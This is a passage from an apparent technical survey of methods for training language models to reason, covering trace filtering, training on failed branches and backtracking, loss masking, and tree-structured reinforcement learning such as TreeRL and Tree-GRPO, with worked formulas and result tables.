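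*Co-PatcheR* (2025) reports the opposite for software repair, where training on traces with wrong results harmed the model. The paper suggests that a model already knows a lot of mathematics, so a flawed trace can still teach it how to lay out a solution, whereas a small model knows too little about software repair to tolerate wrong examples. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

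Filters for length and difficulty have a mixed record as well. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that both lowered performance, attributed this to a loss of variety, and kept all 583,000 traces in its final recipe. Some projects use length as a stand-in for difficulty, but *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) reports that a language model's rating of difficulty often works better. A trace can also be long because it repeats itself, as many of the longest traces in *Co-PatcheR* did, or, in tree data, because the search was bad.

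Discarding every wrong answer also hides how a model fails. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examines problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solves only some of the time. On some of these problems, the model fails often and reaches nearly the same wrong answer each time. A correction could most usefully target these errors, but an answer filter removes every example of them.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

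Suppose 40% of the traces for a multiple-choice question are sound and reach the right answer, while the other 60% guess among four options. A quarter of the guesses are right, which is 15% of all traces. The filter keeps 40% + 15% = 55%, and 15/55, or about 27%, of what it keeps is guesswork. In general, if s is the share of sound traces and g is the chance that a guess is right, the share of guesses among the kept traces is

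$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

The problem gets worse as questions get harder. If only 10% of the traces are sound, 69% of the kept traces are guesses. Searching longer doesn't help, because 16 blind guesses among four options include a right one 99% of the time. Guesses get through less often when there are more possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guesses would make up about 0.15% of the kept traces in the original example.

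However, models rarely guess uniformly, and open-ended questions also produce false positives, which are right answers with unsound reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human annotators looked for skipped essential steps and misread theorems or problems. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model drafted a list of such failures from 680 answers to competition questions, and human experts then checked and revised it. Human review is far too slow for hundreds of thousands of traces.

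A stricter filter is possible when a program can check the steps. *LogicTrack* (2026) keeps a trace only if its final answer is right and a formal logic solver accepts every step on the final path. A rejected step becomes an example of a mistake to correct if everything before it matches the verified path. The resulting set has about 6,000 traces, each with zero, one or several corrections. The method requires translating each step into formal logic, which is impractical for much ordinary mathematical writing.

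### Whole searches or correct paths

Filtering can also remove the failed branches from a trace, leaving only the path to the answer. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compared training on traces with and without the failed branches. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku, so that earlier training couldn't affect the comparison.

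The Countdown training data came from a depth-first search on 500,000 games with four numbers. The search used a simple rule to skip branches that looked unpromising, and it solved only 57% of the games. One model learned to write out whole searches, including those that failed. The other, the direct model, learned only the correct paths from the 285,000 solved games. The Sudoku training set was 2.8 million boards, typically with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The Sudoku search combined guessing with seven standard solving techniques and solved 98% of the boards.

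At test time, the whole-search model wrote one text of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model wrote many short solutions, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of them was right. Qin and colleagues compared the two at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Long texts take more operations per token because the model compares each new token with all earlier ones. By the paper's formula, writing one text of 4,096 tokens with the 17-million-parameter model takes about 39% more operations than writing eight texts of 512 tokens.

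On 200 unseen puzzles per game, the direct model won on Countdown at every compute budget, and the whole-search model won on Sudoku.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons why the whole-search model did worse than the direct model on Countdown. One is that it copied a poor strategy from depth-first search. It tended to visit more dead ends before solving a game when the depth-first search had visited more on the same game. The direct model solved most of its games in fewer than ten attempts. Increasing the model size from 3 million to 144 million parameters improved the direct model but not the whole-search model, which was already close to the limit set by its training data.

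To fix this, they trained a model on a mixture of 32 search strategies. It did better than the original and came close to the strategies' own success rate, but it didn't beat the direct model.

The other reason is that the whole-search model wrote out steps it could have worked out silently. Training on traces with one intermediate step deleted from each line of search forced the model to think one move ahead. With the full 4,096 tokens, this raised the number of solved games from 102 to 124 out of 200, about level with the direct model. The paper says the new model solved every game the old one had, plus others, but its table shows 41 games gained and 19 lost.

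*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) gives separate evidence that models can search without writing text. It studies models that reason in internal states and tracks which answer option is ahead after each internal step. In 32% of cases, a model settled on one option for at least three steps and later switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases. These models differ from ordinary language models, so the result supports the idea of silent search but does not show that the Countdown models used it.

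Qin and colleagues attribute the whole-search model's win on Sudoku to the depth of the tree. A Countdown game with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the rest. They tested this by joining two Countdown games into one longer game, which narrowed the direct model's lead and in some cases reversed it. Shortening Sudoku by filling in ten more cells narrowed the whole-search model's lead at 38 million parameters, but the result at 17 million was unclear. Search quality probably also matters, because the search that the model copies succeeds 98% of the time on Sudoku but only 57% of the time on Countdown.

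After reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same Countdown training games, with a reward for correct solutions, the whole-search model solved nearly 70% of the test games at the largest budget. The search it had learned from solved only 57%, and the model's pattern of mistakes no longer matched that search. The direct model solved 42.5% with a single answer, but its answers had become so similar that sampling more of them added little. Fine-tuning data that looks worse before reinforcement learning can therefore be the better starting point.

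The direct model's success before GRPO also depended on a verifier that could pick the right solution out of many. When Qin and colleagues replaced the verifier with a majority vote, the direct model performed about as well as with a single answer.

### Training on the correction without the mistake

Between keeping a failed branch and deleting it, there is a third option, masking, which leaves the wrong step in the text but out of the loss. Yang, Zhu and colleagues use it in *Step Back to Leap Forward*. Each of their backtracking examples consists of a question x, a correct beginning u, a wrong step e and a special marker b that means "go back". The loss for one example is

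$$L_{\text{back}} = -\log P_\theta(u \mid x) - \log P_\theta(b \mid x, u, e)$$

The other half of the training data consists of complete correct solutions with the ordinary loss.

Yang and colleagues constructed the errors for Countdown artificially. A fifth were moves off the correct path, two fifths were false equations, and two fifths used numbers that weren't available. Most of the examples therefore teach the model to notice invalid steps, which is easier than recognizing a valid step that doesn't lead to a solution.

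At answer time, a program samples N continuations. For some of those with the marker, it goes back one step and samples again. It then picks the finished solution that the model gives the highest average probability per token. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on correct paths solved 28.6% of the test games with its single most likely answer. After training on the backtracking data, it solved 73.5% with N = 32 and one round of backtracking.

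Very little of this gain came from returning to earlier steps. With the same N and no backtracking, the model solved 70.7%. Without the search program, the model trained on backtracking data solved 28.9%, about the same as the model trained on correct paths. The marker seems to have helped mainly by flagging bad candidates for the program to discard. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 64.1%, less than the smaller model.

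Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the correct paths the search had found. Its single-answer accuracy rose by about 40 points after one round and exceeded the search's accuracy after three. The final model needed no search program and no backtracking. The 2026 published version of *Step Back to Leap Forward* adds a maze task, on which the method also improved results.

Masking works outside puzzles as well. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, applied it to agents that repair software. They took 5,000 runs in which a teacher model had fixed the problem and 5,000 in which it had failed. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the harmful steps in the failed runs, and the loss skipped them. They then tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

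| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, and failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

Masking beat the usual filter by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Even without masking, a model trained only on failed runs solved about 28%, because most steps in a failed run are reasonable.

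The labels were poor. On 444 steps that humans also labeled, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones. It also marked 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs as harmful, and masking those too lowered the score to 29.4%. Masking with a noisy critic can make otherwise discarded data useful, but it can also damage good data.

### How many backtracks the data should contain

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of returns directly. They constructed traces with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last sound decision point and then the correct path. After fine-tuning each model on these traces, they trained it with reinforcement learning, giving 0.9 points for a right answer and 0.1 for the required format.

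The three tasks were Arc-1D (finding the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells), Countdown with four to six numbers, and full-size Sudoku. In the table, "low" means one return, "medium" means two (five for Sudoku), and "high" means three (ten for Sudoku). The scores are the percentages of problems solved with a single answer after reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | None | Low | Medium | High |
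|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5 3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5 7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
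| Sudoku, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Models did best with no returns on Arc-1D, one on Countdown, and five or ten on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. The pattern within each task is fairly consistent across models, but three tasks are little evidence for a general rule. The smaller Qwen model solved no Sudoku boards with one or ten returns, even though five helped. Those two runs probably broke down, which shows how unstable this training can be.

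Length could explain part of the Countdown result. The paper reports an average of 109 tokens for the data without returns and 796 for the data with one, so the second model also had many more tokens to work with. However, the models trained on two and three returns did worse than the model trained on one, even though their data had similar average lengths, so length alone can't explain the peak at one return.

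The Countdown scores are surprisingly close to those of Qin and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, their direct model reached 42.5% with one answer and their whole-search model reached nearly 70%. Here the smaller Qwen model scored 38.9% without returns and 69.7% with one return. The match is partly coincidence, because the puzzles and models differ, but in both experiments the model trained on backtracking data did better after reinforcement learning when each model got a single attempt.

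Two follow-up tests extend the result a little. On Countdown, a newer 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5, again did best with one return, at 47.6% against 35.2% with none. On MATH, a model with half a billion parameters scored 25.7% with one return and 20.8% with none. But a much stronger model had rewritten the MATH solutions to insert the mistake and the correction, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's writing.

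Cai and colleagues also tested how much correctness matters in this stage by fine-tuning models on their own earlier traces, using either only those with right answers or only those with wrong ones. After reinforcement learning, the results were similar on most of the eight tasks tested. On Countdown, the two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.5% and 40.5%. Training largely failed when they paired each question with the trace for a different question. A wrong attempt at the right question still trains the model to work from the numbers it is given, which a mismatched trace cannot do.

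### Why correct paths alone don't teach backtracking

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that, in a simple model of reasoning, reinforcement learning with a length penalty teaches backtracking but fine-tuning on shortest paths does not. The paper models reasoning as a walk through a maze. From the start, the walker reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch is a row of K "diamonds" that ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. A diamond is a set of L parallel edges joining the same two points.

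The policy is a table that gives the probability of each next move, based only on the current edge and the direction of travel. Before training, it chooses uniformly among the available moves, including turning around. Fine-tuning on shortest paths pushes the probability of continuing forward towards 1. It doesn't change the probabilities of the moves that follow turning around, because the loss depends only on situations in the data, and a shortest path never contains a backward move.

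At a wrong leaf, this policy is in trouble. To get back across a diamond, it must first take one of the L edges backward, with probability L/(L + 1), and then choose the single edge that leads further back over the L edges that lead forward again, with probability 1/(L + 1). If it turns forward at any point, its training carries it all the way back to the leaf. With L = 5, it crosses one diamond with probability 5/36, or about 14%. It crosses three in a row about once in 370 tries. When L is large, the chance per diamond is close to 1/L, and Wei and Kim show that the total search time grows as

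$$W L^K \ \text{ after fine-tuning on shortest paths,} \qquad W K \ \text{ after reinforcement learning.}$$

In reinforcement learning, the policy walks through the maze itself and so gets stuck in wrong branches. The reward for a walk y towards target x is

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ reaches } x\} - \beta\,|y|$$

where |y| is the number of moves and β is the size of the penalty. The walk continues until it reaches the target, so the correctness part is always 1 and only the length distinguishes one walk from another. Turning forward again in a wrong branch makes the walk longer. Training therefore raises the probability of continuing backward until the walker is out of the branch. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and five edges per diamond, the trained policy needed about 900 moves on average.

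The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- The policy has no memory beyond its current edge, and it ignores which target it was asked to find, so it has to search blindly.
- Before fine-tuning, it has learned the maze exactly and moves at random in it.
- All branches have the same shape, and the choice at the fork stays random throughout.
- The fine-tuning data contain only shortest paths.
- Reinforcement learning follows the exact average gradient, using only its sign, instead of an estimate from a limited number of walks.

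Real language models violate most of these assumptions. Their context includes what they have already tried, and their training text includes people correcting mistakes. They also use the same weights for every step, so training on forward steps can change how they behave after an error. Even in the maze, adding only enough memory to stop the walker from using the same edge twice in the same direction cuts the search time after fine-tuning from WL^K to WKL. The exponential gap is therefore a poor guide to practice, but its cause still applies to real models, which get no direct training signal for situations that never appear in their data.

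Wei and Kim also prove that fine-tuning gives the shorter search time, WK, when the training data are walks from the policy trained by reinforcement learning, because those walks include the retreats.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, ran a similar comparison with a real language model. The model had to find a path through a graph while seeing only the exits from its current position, so a move could look fine but lead to a dead end several moves later. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned only on correct paths solved 3.8% of the graphs. When the data also included failed branches and the right points to return to, it solved 76.5%, without reinforcement learning.

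### When to keep failed branches

The graph task is an ideal case for keeping failed branches. The model lacks the information to avoid wrong turns, however hard it thinks, and a program can identify exactly where each branch fails. Beresnev and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where all the information is visible from the start. With failed branches kept, the share of problems solved rose from 65% to 82% on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards, and from 29% to 50% on Blocksworld, a planning task with stacks of blocks. But backtracking helped with only about 11% of the nearly 700 Blocksworld problems that only the new model could solve. Most of the Blocksworld gain must have come from something else in the procedure, such as the extra correct solutions found during exploration.

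More training on failed branches did not always help. On Sudoku, training for three passes over them instead of one made the model better at choosing where to return, but usually lowered the share of boards it solved.

Failed branches can also interfere with what follows them. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. For every model, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong than other traces for the same question. Deleting the failed branches from incorrect traces raised accuracy substantially. This suggests that a model remains influenced by a mistake it has rejected, and that the correlation is not only due to struggling models trying more things.

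*ARBOR* (2026) comes to a milder conclusion, that abandoning an unfinished branch mostly wastes tokens because the model usually reaches the answer anyway. The more serious error is to leave a complete, correct solution and try again. Between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained a correct solution that the model had abandoned. Training traces should therefore also show the model stopping once it has checked a correct answer.

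Keeping failed branches in the traces makes the most sense when the tree is deep, mistakes show up late, and a program can identify both the dead end and the right place to return to. The search that produced the traces should also solve most of the problems, unless later reinforcement learning can correct the habits the model learns from it. Backtracking is more useful when the model gets only one attempt. If a program can replace the failed branch with a short note about what went wrong, as Beresnev and colleagues did, the model can learn to backtrack without keeping that branch in its context.

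Correct paths are the better choice when solutions are short and a verifier can pick the best of many attempts that each take little compute, as in Countdown before reinforcement learning. They are also safer when no one can reliably identify the wrong step.

Most mathematics problems fall between these cases. Their solutions can be long, but the labels for wrong steps are noisy, and ASTRO's search traces added only two to four points. A sensible starting point is a set of correct solutions plus a smaller number of traces that contain one or two returns, with the loss masked on the wrong steps. A project can test whether the returns help by training a second model on the same number of tokens of straight solutions, then giving both models the same reinforcement learning.

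## Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward

The simplest training reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. It doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is structured as a tree, so developers who want tree-structured reasoning have to introduce it some other way. They can ask the model to write a tree inside each trace and reward only the final answer. Or they can let the model write ordinary chains and sample its answers during training as branches of one tree, which shows where correct and incorrect answers diverge.

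### Trees written inside one trace

*ToTRL* (2025) taught a model to write trees with no search data and no SFT on trees. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, already wrote long reasoning traces. *ToTRL* prompted it to reason as a tree of thoughts without skipping steps, and to list every solution to each puzzle.

The training set had 1,440 computer-generated puzzles, half of them 6 × 6 Sudoku boards and half alphametics, sums in which each letter stands for a different digit. The alphametic EEM + EGYM = EYME, for example, has four solutions, including 663 + 6073 = 6736. The model has to find all four, so it can't stop at the first branch that works.

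An answer earned +1 if it had the required format and listed exactly the right set of solutions. Every other answer earned −1, even one with three of the four solutions. This strict gating prevents the model from earning points for a correctly formatted tree with a wrong answer.

The training program calculated each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers to the same puzzle from that answer's reward. Unlike GRPO, it did not divide by the standard deviation. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, so if one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1 − (−1) = 2, and each wrong answer's advantage is −1 − (−1/3) = −2/3. The program also left out GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the new way of reasoning requires the model to change a lot.

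Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before its reply, and a non-thinking mode, in which it replies directly. Training began with 1,080 puzzles in non-thinking mode, so the model wrote its tree in the reply, and then used thinking mode for the remaining 360. Thinking mode came second because the model's tendency to reason in a straight line is strongest there, which makes it hard to introduce reasoning in trees there first. The run made one pass through the puzzles on four A100 GPUs, using a tiny fraction of the compute that ASTRO's reinforcement learning used.

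The table compares the trained model's scores, in percent, with those of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. Only the first two kinds of puzzle appeared in training.

| Test | Puzzles | Qwen3-8B | After ToTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 Sudoku | 50 | 66.0 | 80.0 |
| Alphametics | 200 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
| 5 × 5 crosswords | 50 | 37.8 | 50.8 |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 50 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Knights and knaves (who is lying?) | 140 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
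| Poker 24 | 160 | 46.8 | 60.3 |
| Make 24 | 160 | 61.4 | 66.1 |

The trained model also did better on mathematics, although its training included only puzzles. It solved one more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025, and its score on AMC 2023 rose from 90% to 95%. All the differences favour the trained model, but several are small enough to be due to chance. On 9 × 9 Sudoku, for example, it solved 13 boards instead of 9.

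Much of the improvement depends on the tree prompt. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the trained model scored 35.0% on crosswords, 20.0% on 9 × 9 Sudoku and 51.9% on Poker 24, close to the original model's scores. The original model did not benefit from the tree prompt, which cut its score on knights and knaves from 95.0% to 70.0%. Training therefore taught the model to reason well in the requested style. But the model had practised only with that prompt, so it would probably do best with it whether or not reasoning in trees helps. *ToTRL* has no comparison model trained on the same puzzles with an ordinary prompt, so its results cannot separate the gain due to trees from the gain due to practice with puzzles.

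In the paper's Poker 24 results, accuracy rose more on puzzles with one solution (from 70.0% to 90.0%) than on those with four (from 36.9% to 40.6%). Yet the paper describes the advantage of trees as largest for puzzles with many solutions, and attributes the gains on the two 24 games to a tree's ability to follow several solutions at once.

The stage without thinking seems to help. A model trained only in the thinking mode scored 16.0% on 9 × 9 Sudoku and 53.2% on Make 24, both lower than the original Qwen3-8B's scores. This comparison may also reflect the amount of training, since the second stage had only a quarter of the puzzles.

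### Practice answers sampled as a tree

Sampling the practice answers as a tree requires a fast search, because the model has to generate new answers after every update. MCTS is a poor fit because it runs many rounds one after another, while the software that runs language models is fastest when it generates many answers in parallel. In tests by Hou and colleagues, MCTS also found a correct answer less often than sampling answers separately did with the same compute.

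Their method, TreeRL, generates text in only two rounds. The first produces six complete answers, and the second adds 24 new endings that fork from the tokens the model was least certain about. TreeRL measures uncertainty by −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token it generated. It skips tokens near the end, where a fork would only restate the answer. Common forking points include mathematical symbols and words such as "Since", "But" and "wait".

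Forks occur on average about halfway through an answer, so a new ending takes about half as many tokens as a whole answer. By that estimate, the 30 answers take as many tokens as 18 separate ones. In a test on 500 competition problems, the tree used 22,268 tokens per problem, while 16 separate answers used 19,858, or 11% fewer. The tree contained at least one correct answer for 56.9% of the problems, compared with 52.4% for the separate answers and 54.8% for a tree with randomly placed forks.

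After the verifier has checked all the endings, the program gives each step s a value V(s), the share of correct answers among those that contain the step. It compares this value with the value of the whole question (the root) and with the value of the preceding step (the parent):

$$A(s) = \frac{[V(s) - V(\text{root})] + [V(s) - V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Here n(s) is the number of answers that contain the step. Suppose a question has eight answers, four of which begin with step A and four with step B:

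```
question    V = 0.50
├─ A        V = 0.75    endings: 1 1 1 0
└─ B        V = 0.25    endings: 1 0 0 0
```

The root is also the parent of A, so both comparisons give 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Their sum is 0.5, and dividing by √4 gives step A an advantage of 0.25. Step B gets −0.25. For a single ending, n is 1, so the sum is unchanged. The wrong ending after A gets (0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.75) = −1.25, while each wrong ending after B gets (0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.25) = −0.75. A wrong ending is therefore penalized more when it follows the more promising step. For the same reason, the correct ending after B gets 1.25, while each correct ending after A gets only 0.75.

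A shared step appears in several training texts, so dividing by the square root reduces its total weight. Step A occurs in four texts, so without the division it would count four times at 0.5, for a total of 2. The division reduces the total to 1. Removing the square root lowered the average score on the six tests by 1.9 points, and removing the comparison with the parent lowered it by 1.3.

Most of TreeRL's lead over separate sampling, 44.5% to 41.6%, came from having nearly twice as many answers to learn from for a similar number of generated tokens. In another of these experiments, Hou and colleagues kept the step advantages but trained on only 16 of the 30 answers. The average fell to about 41.3%, no better than training on 16 separate answers, so the advantages alone did not produce a gain in this experiment. Training on the extra answers took longer computation, and sampling a tree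 took about twice as long as sampling separate answers because current software has no special support for it.

### Four other ways to assign credit

Later methods keep the general plan and change where the answers fork or how the results turn into advantages.

*TreeRPO* forks into eight continuations after every 384 tokens, up to three levels deep, and compares each step only with its siblings, the other continuations from the same point. To compute advantages, it divides by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the siblings' average value, instead of by the standard deviation as GRPO does. GRPO would give siblings with values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 the same advantages as siblings with 0, 0, 1 and 1, whereas TreeRPO gives the first set advantages of only ±0.04. However, μ(1 − μ) is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, not its standard deviation, so siblings with a mix of 0s and 1s get advantages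 at least twice as large as in GRPO, although the paper describes the change as keeping GRPO's original scale.

*TreePO* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also cuts answers into pieces of fixed length. It compares each complete answer with several groups of answers. The largest group contains all answers to the question, and each smaller group contains only the answers that share a longer beginning with the answer being compared. The method averages these comparisons and rescales the result to get the final advantage.

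Tree-GRPO, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains agents that use a search engine. Each step consists of a thought, a search query and the search result, and the program starts new branches at randomly chosen steps. Each answer gets the sum of two GRPO advantages, one relative to the answers in its tree and one relative to all the answers to the question.

*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) forks wherever the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, except at listed formatting tokens. It calculates an ordinary GRPO advantage for every complete answer, then gives each token the average advantage of all the answers that contain it.

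Applied to the eight answers above, the formulas give these advantages:

| Method | Step A | Right ending after A | Wrong ending after A | Right ending after B | Wrong ending after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| TreeAdv | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| TreeRL | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| TreePO | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.63 | −0.38 |
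| Tree-GRPO | 0.50 | 1.58 | −2.73 | 2.73 | −1.58 |
| TreeRPO | 1.00 | 1.33 | −4.00 | 4.00 | −1.33 |

For methods that score only whole answers, the figure for step A is the average over the four answers that contain it. The TreePO figures are values before rescaling, and the Tree-GRPO figures are calculated with A and B as separate trees. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since the overall scale also depends on the learning rate.

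TreeRL, TreePO, Tree-GRPO and TreeRPO all penalize a wrong ending more heavily after the good step than after the bad one. GRPO and TreeAdv penalize it equally after either step, and their rows are identical. The four copies of step A get 1, 1, 1 and −1 in GRPO and 0.5 each in TreeAdv, so the total is 2 in both. By the formulas in the paper, the two methods make the same update to a shared token unless GRPO's limit on probability changes takes effect. Any large gain from TreeAdv would therefore have to come mainly from sampling the answers as a tree, rather than from redistributing the credit.

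### Gains for the same number of tokens

The experiments used different budgets, which matter as much as the scores. Each row below gives one main result from one paper, averaged over that paper's own tests, so the rows cannot be compared.

| Method and model | Budget relative to separate sampling | Separate | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRL, Qwen2.5 14B | About 12% more tokens, nearly twice the answers | 41.6 | 44.5 |
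| Tree-GRPO, Qwen2.5 3B | Equal tokens and searches, 1.5 times the answers | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| TreeAdv, Qwen3 8B (thinking) | Equal number of answers | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| TreePO, Qwen2.5 7B | Equal number of answers | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| TreeRPO, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Up to 24 times the tokens | 32.6 | 35.5 |

TreeRPO could generate up to about 24 times as many tokens as the GRPO run. A full tree has 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 pieces of 384 tokens, or about 224,000 tokens, while the GRPO run generated eight answers of at most 1,152 tokens each. The real ratio was lower because many branches end early, but a gain of 2.9 points is not evidence of efficiency when the token limits are so different.

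Tree-GRPO has the most careful comparison. On questions that require facts from several documents, the experimenters repeated the training with four budgets, expressed as the number of whole answers that the same tokens and searches would pay for:

| Budget per question | Separate answers | Best tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

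Tree sampling with a budget of 4 did better than separate sampling with a budget of 16. But its lead shrank as the budget grew, and was largest where separate sampling barely learned to use the search engine. On simpler questions that need only one search, the two methods finished within a point of each other at the largest budget.

The same paper measures the benefits of extra answers and better credit assignment separately. With a budget of 4, ordinary GRPO advantages on the tree's answers raised the score from 31.8 to 33.8, and adding the comparison within each tree raised it to 36.8. Both parts helped here, unlike in the TreeRL experiment. This may be because an agent's steps have clear boundaries, so a fork separates two real decisions. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* similarly argues that both the branching and the unit that receives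 credit matter.

Comparisons within a tree are unreliable when the tree is small. Training on the within-tree advantage alone collapsed with a budget of 4, where each of the two trees had only three answers. With seven answers per tree, training was stable and the model scored 34.6.

TreePO's lead of 11.6 points is harder to interpret because its scores are for majority votes among 16 answers and the GRPO run used for comparison was unstable. Tree sampling with GRPO's ordinary advantages raised the score from 46.6% to 54.6%, and the new advantages and extra forks at the start added the rest. The reported savings of 12% to 43% in GPU hours were measured when sampling answers with the finished models. The score dropped by 3.5 points at the largest saving but was almost unchanged at a saving of 22%.

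Cao and colleagues trained five models, two of them in both thinking and non-thinking modes. TreeAdv's average score was usually one to three points higher than GRPO's, and its answers were shorter. For the 8-billion-parameter model in thinking mode, the average length fell from 15,693 to 12,073 tokens. But the team picked each run's best checkpoint by its results on the test problems, which raises every score. In one case, both methods lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter model in thinking mode, from 57.5% before training to 55.8% with GRPO and 56.7% with TreeAdv.

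Tree sampling shortens answers with some methods but not others. Answers became 18% shorter with TreeRPO, but TreePO's most accurate setting produced the largest growth in length, and agents trained with Tree-GRPO made more searches, three per question instead of 2.4.

*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) builds a tree without special sampling. It samples answers separately, merges those that begin with the same text, and uses the success rate of each shared beginning as its value. With models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this method did better than GRPO and PPO on mathematics and medical questions in about the same training time.

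### Why several endings improve the estimate

If a program samples only one ending from a line of reasoning, a good line with bad luck looks the same as a bad one. Sampling more lines of reasoning makes the group average more accurate, but each line still has only one result to its name. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, turned this observation into a formula. With K lines of reasoning and M endings for each, the variance of one line's estimated advantage approaches, as K grows,

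$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{M\,\sigma_\pi^2}$$

Here σ_R² is the variance of the reward among endings from the same line, and σ_π² is the variance of the true success rates among different lines. The expression does not contain K, so adding lines can't reduce it, but doubling the number of endings, M, halves it.

Suppose half the lines succeed 75% of the time, like A, and half 25% of the time, like B. For a line like A, σ_R² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, σ_π² is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the true advantage is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 1. With one ending, the standard error is √3 ≈ 1.73, which is larger than the advantage itself. It falls to 0.87 with four endings and 0.43 with sixteen.

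The result is approximate for GRPO-style advantages and assumes that the lines of reasoning are independent and the sampling temperature is fixed. It also covers only the estimate for a single line. An update averages over many lines and questions, so sampling more lines still makes the whole update less noisy. The formula explains why branching can be efficient, but it doesn't prove that training needs branching.

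Wang and colleagues tested the idea with the simplest possible tree, which forks only where the reasoning ends and the written solution begins. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 answers per question. With 16 separate chains of reasoning and one solution for each, a training step took 225 seconds and the model reached 65.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With four chains and four solutions for each, a step took 133 seconds and the model reached 70.6%. For a 4-billion-parameter text model, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 17.9% and 18.1%, but the tree was again faster, taking about 55% of the time.

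### Loss of variety

A correctness reward can make a model's answers more accurate but less varied. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems with a single answer. With 64 answers per problem, it almost certainly solves all ten. If training makes it always solve five of them and never the other five, its single-answer accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, but its pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Something similar happened to the direct Countdown model described earlier, which gained little from extra samples after GRPO.

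Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, cite several 2025 studies arguing that reinforcement learning often fails to extend what a model can solve with many attempts. They tested whether the choice of practice answers could change this. In nine GRPO runs, they varied the difficulty of the training problems and the number of answers per problem (4, 8 or 16). Using more answers slightly improved average accuracy in every case. It also improved pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, when the training problems were hard, but lowered it when they were easy. They attribute the drop to extra correct answers to easy problems, which mostly reinforce solutions the model already knows.

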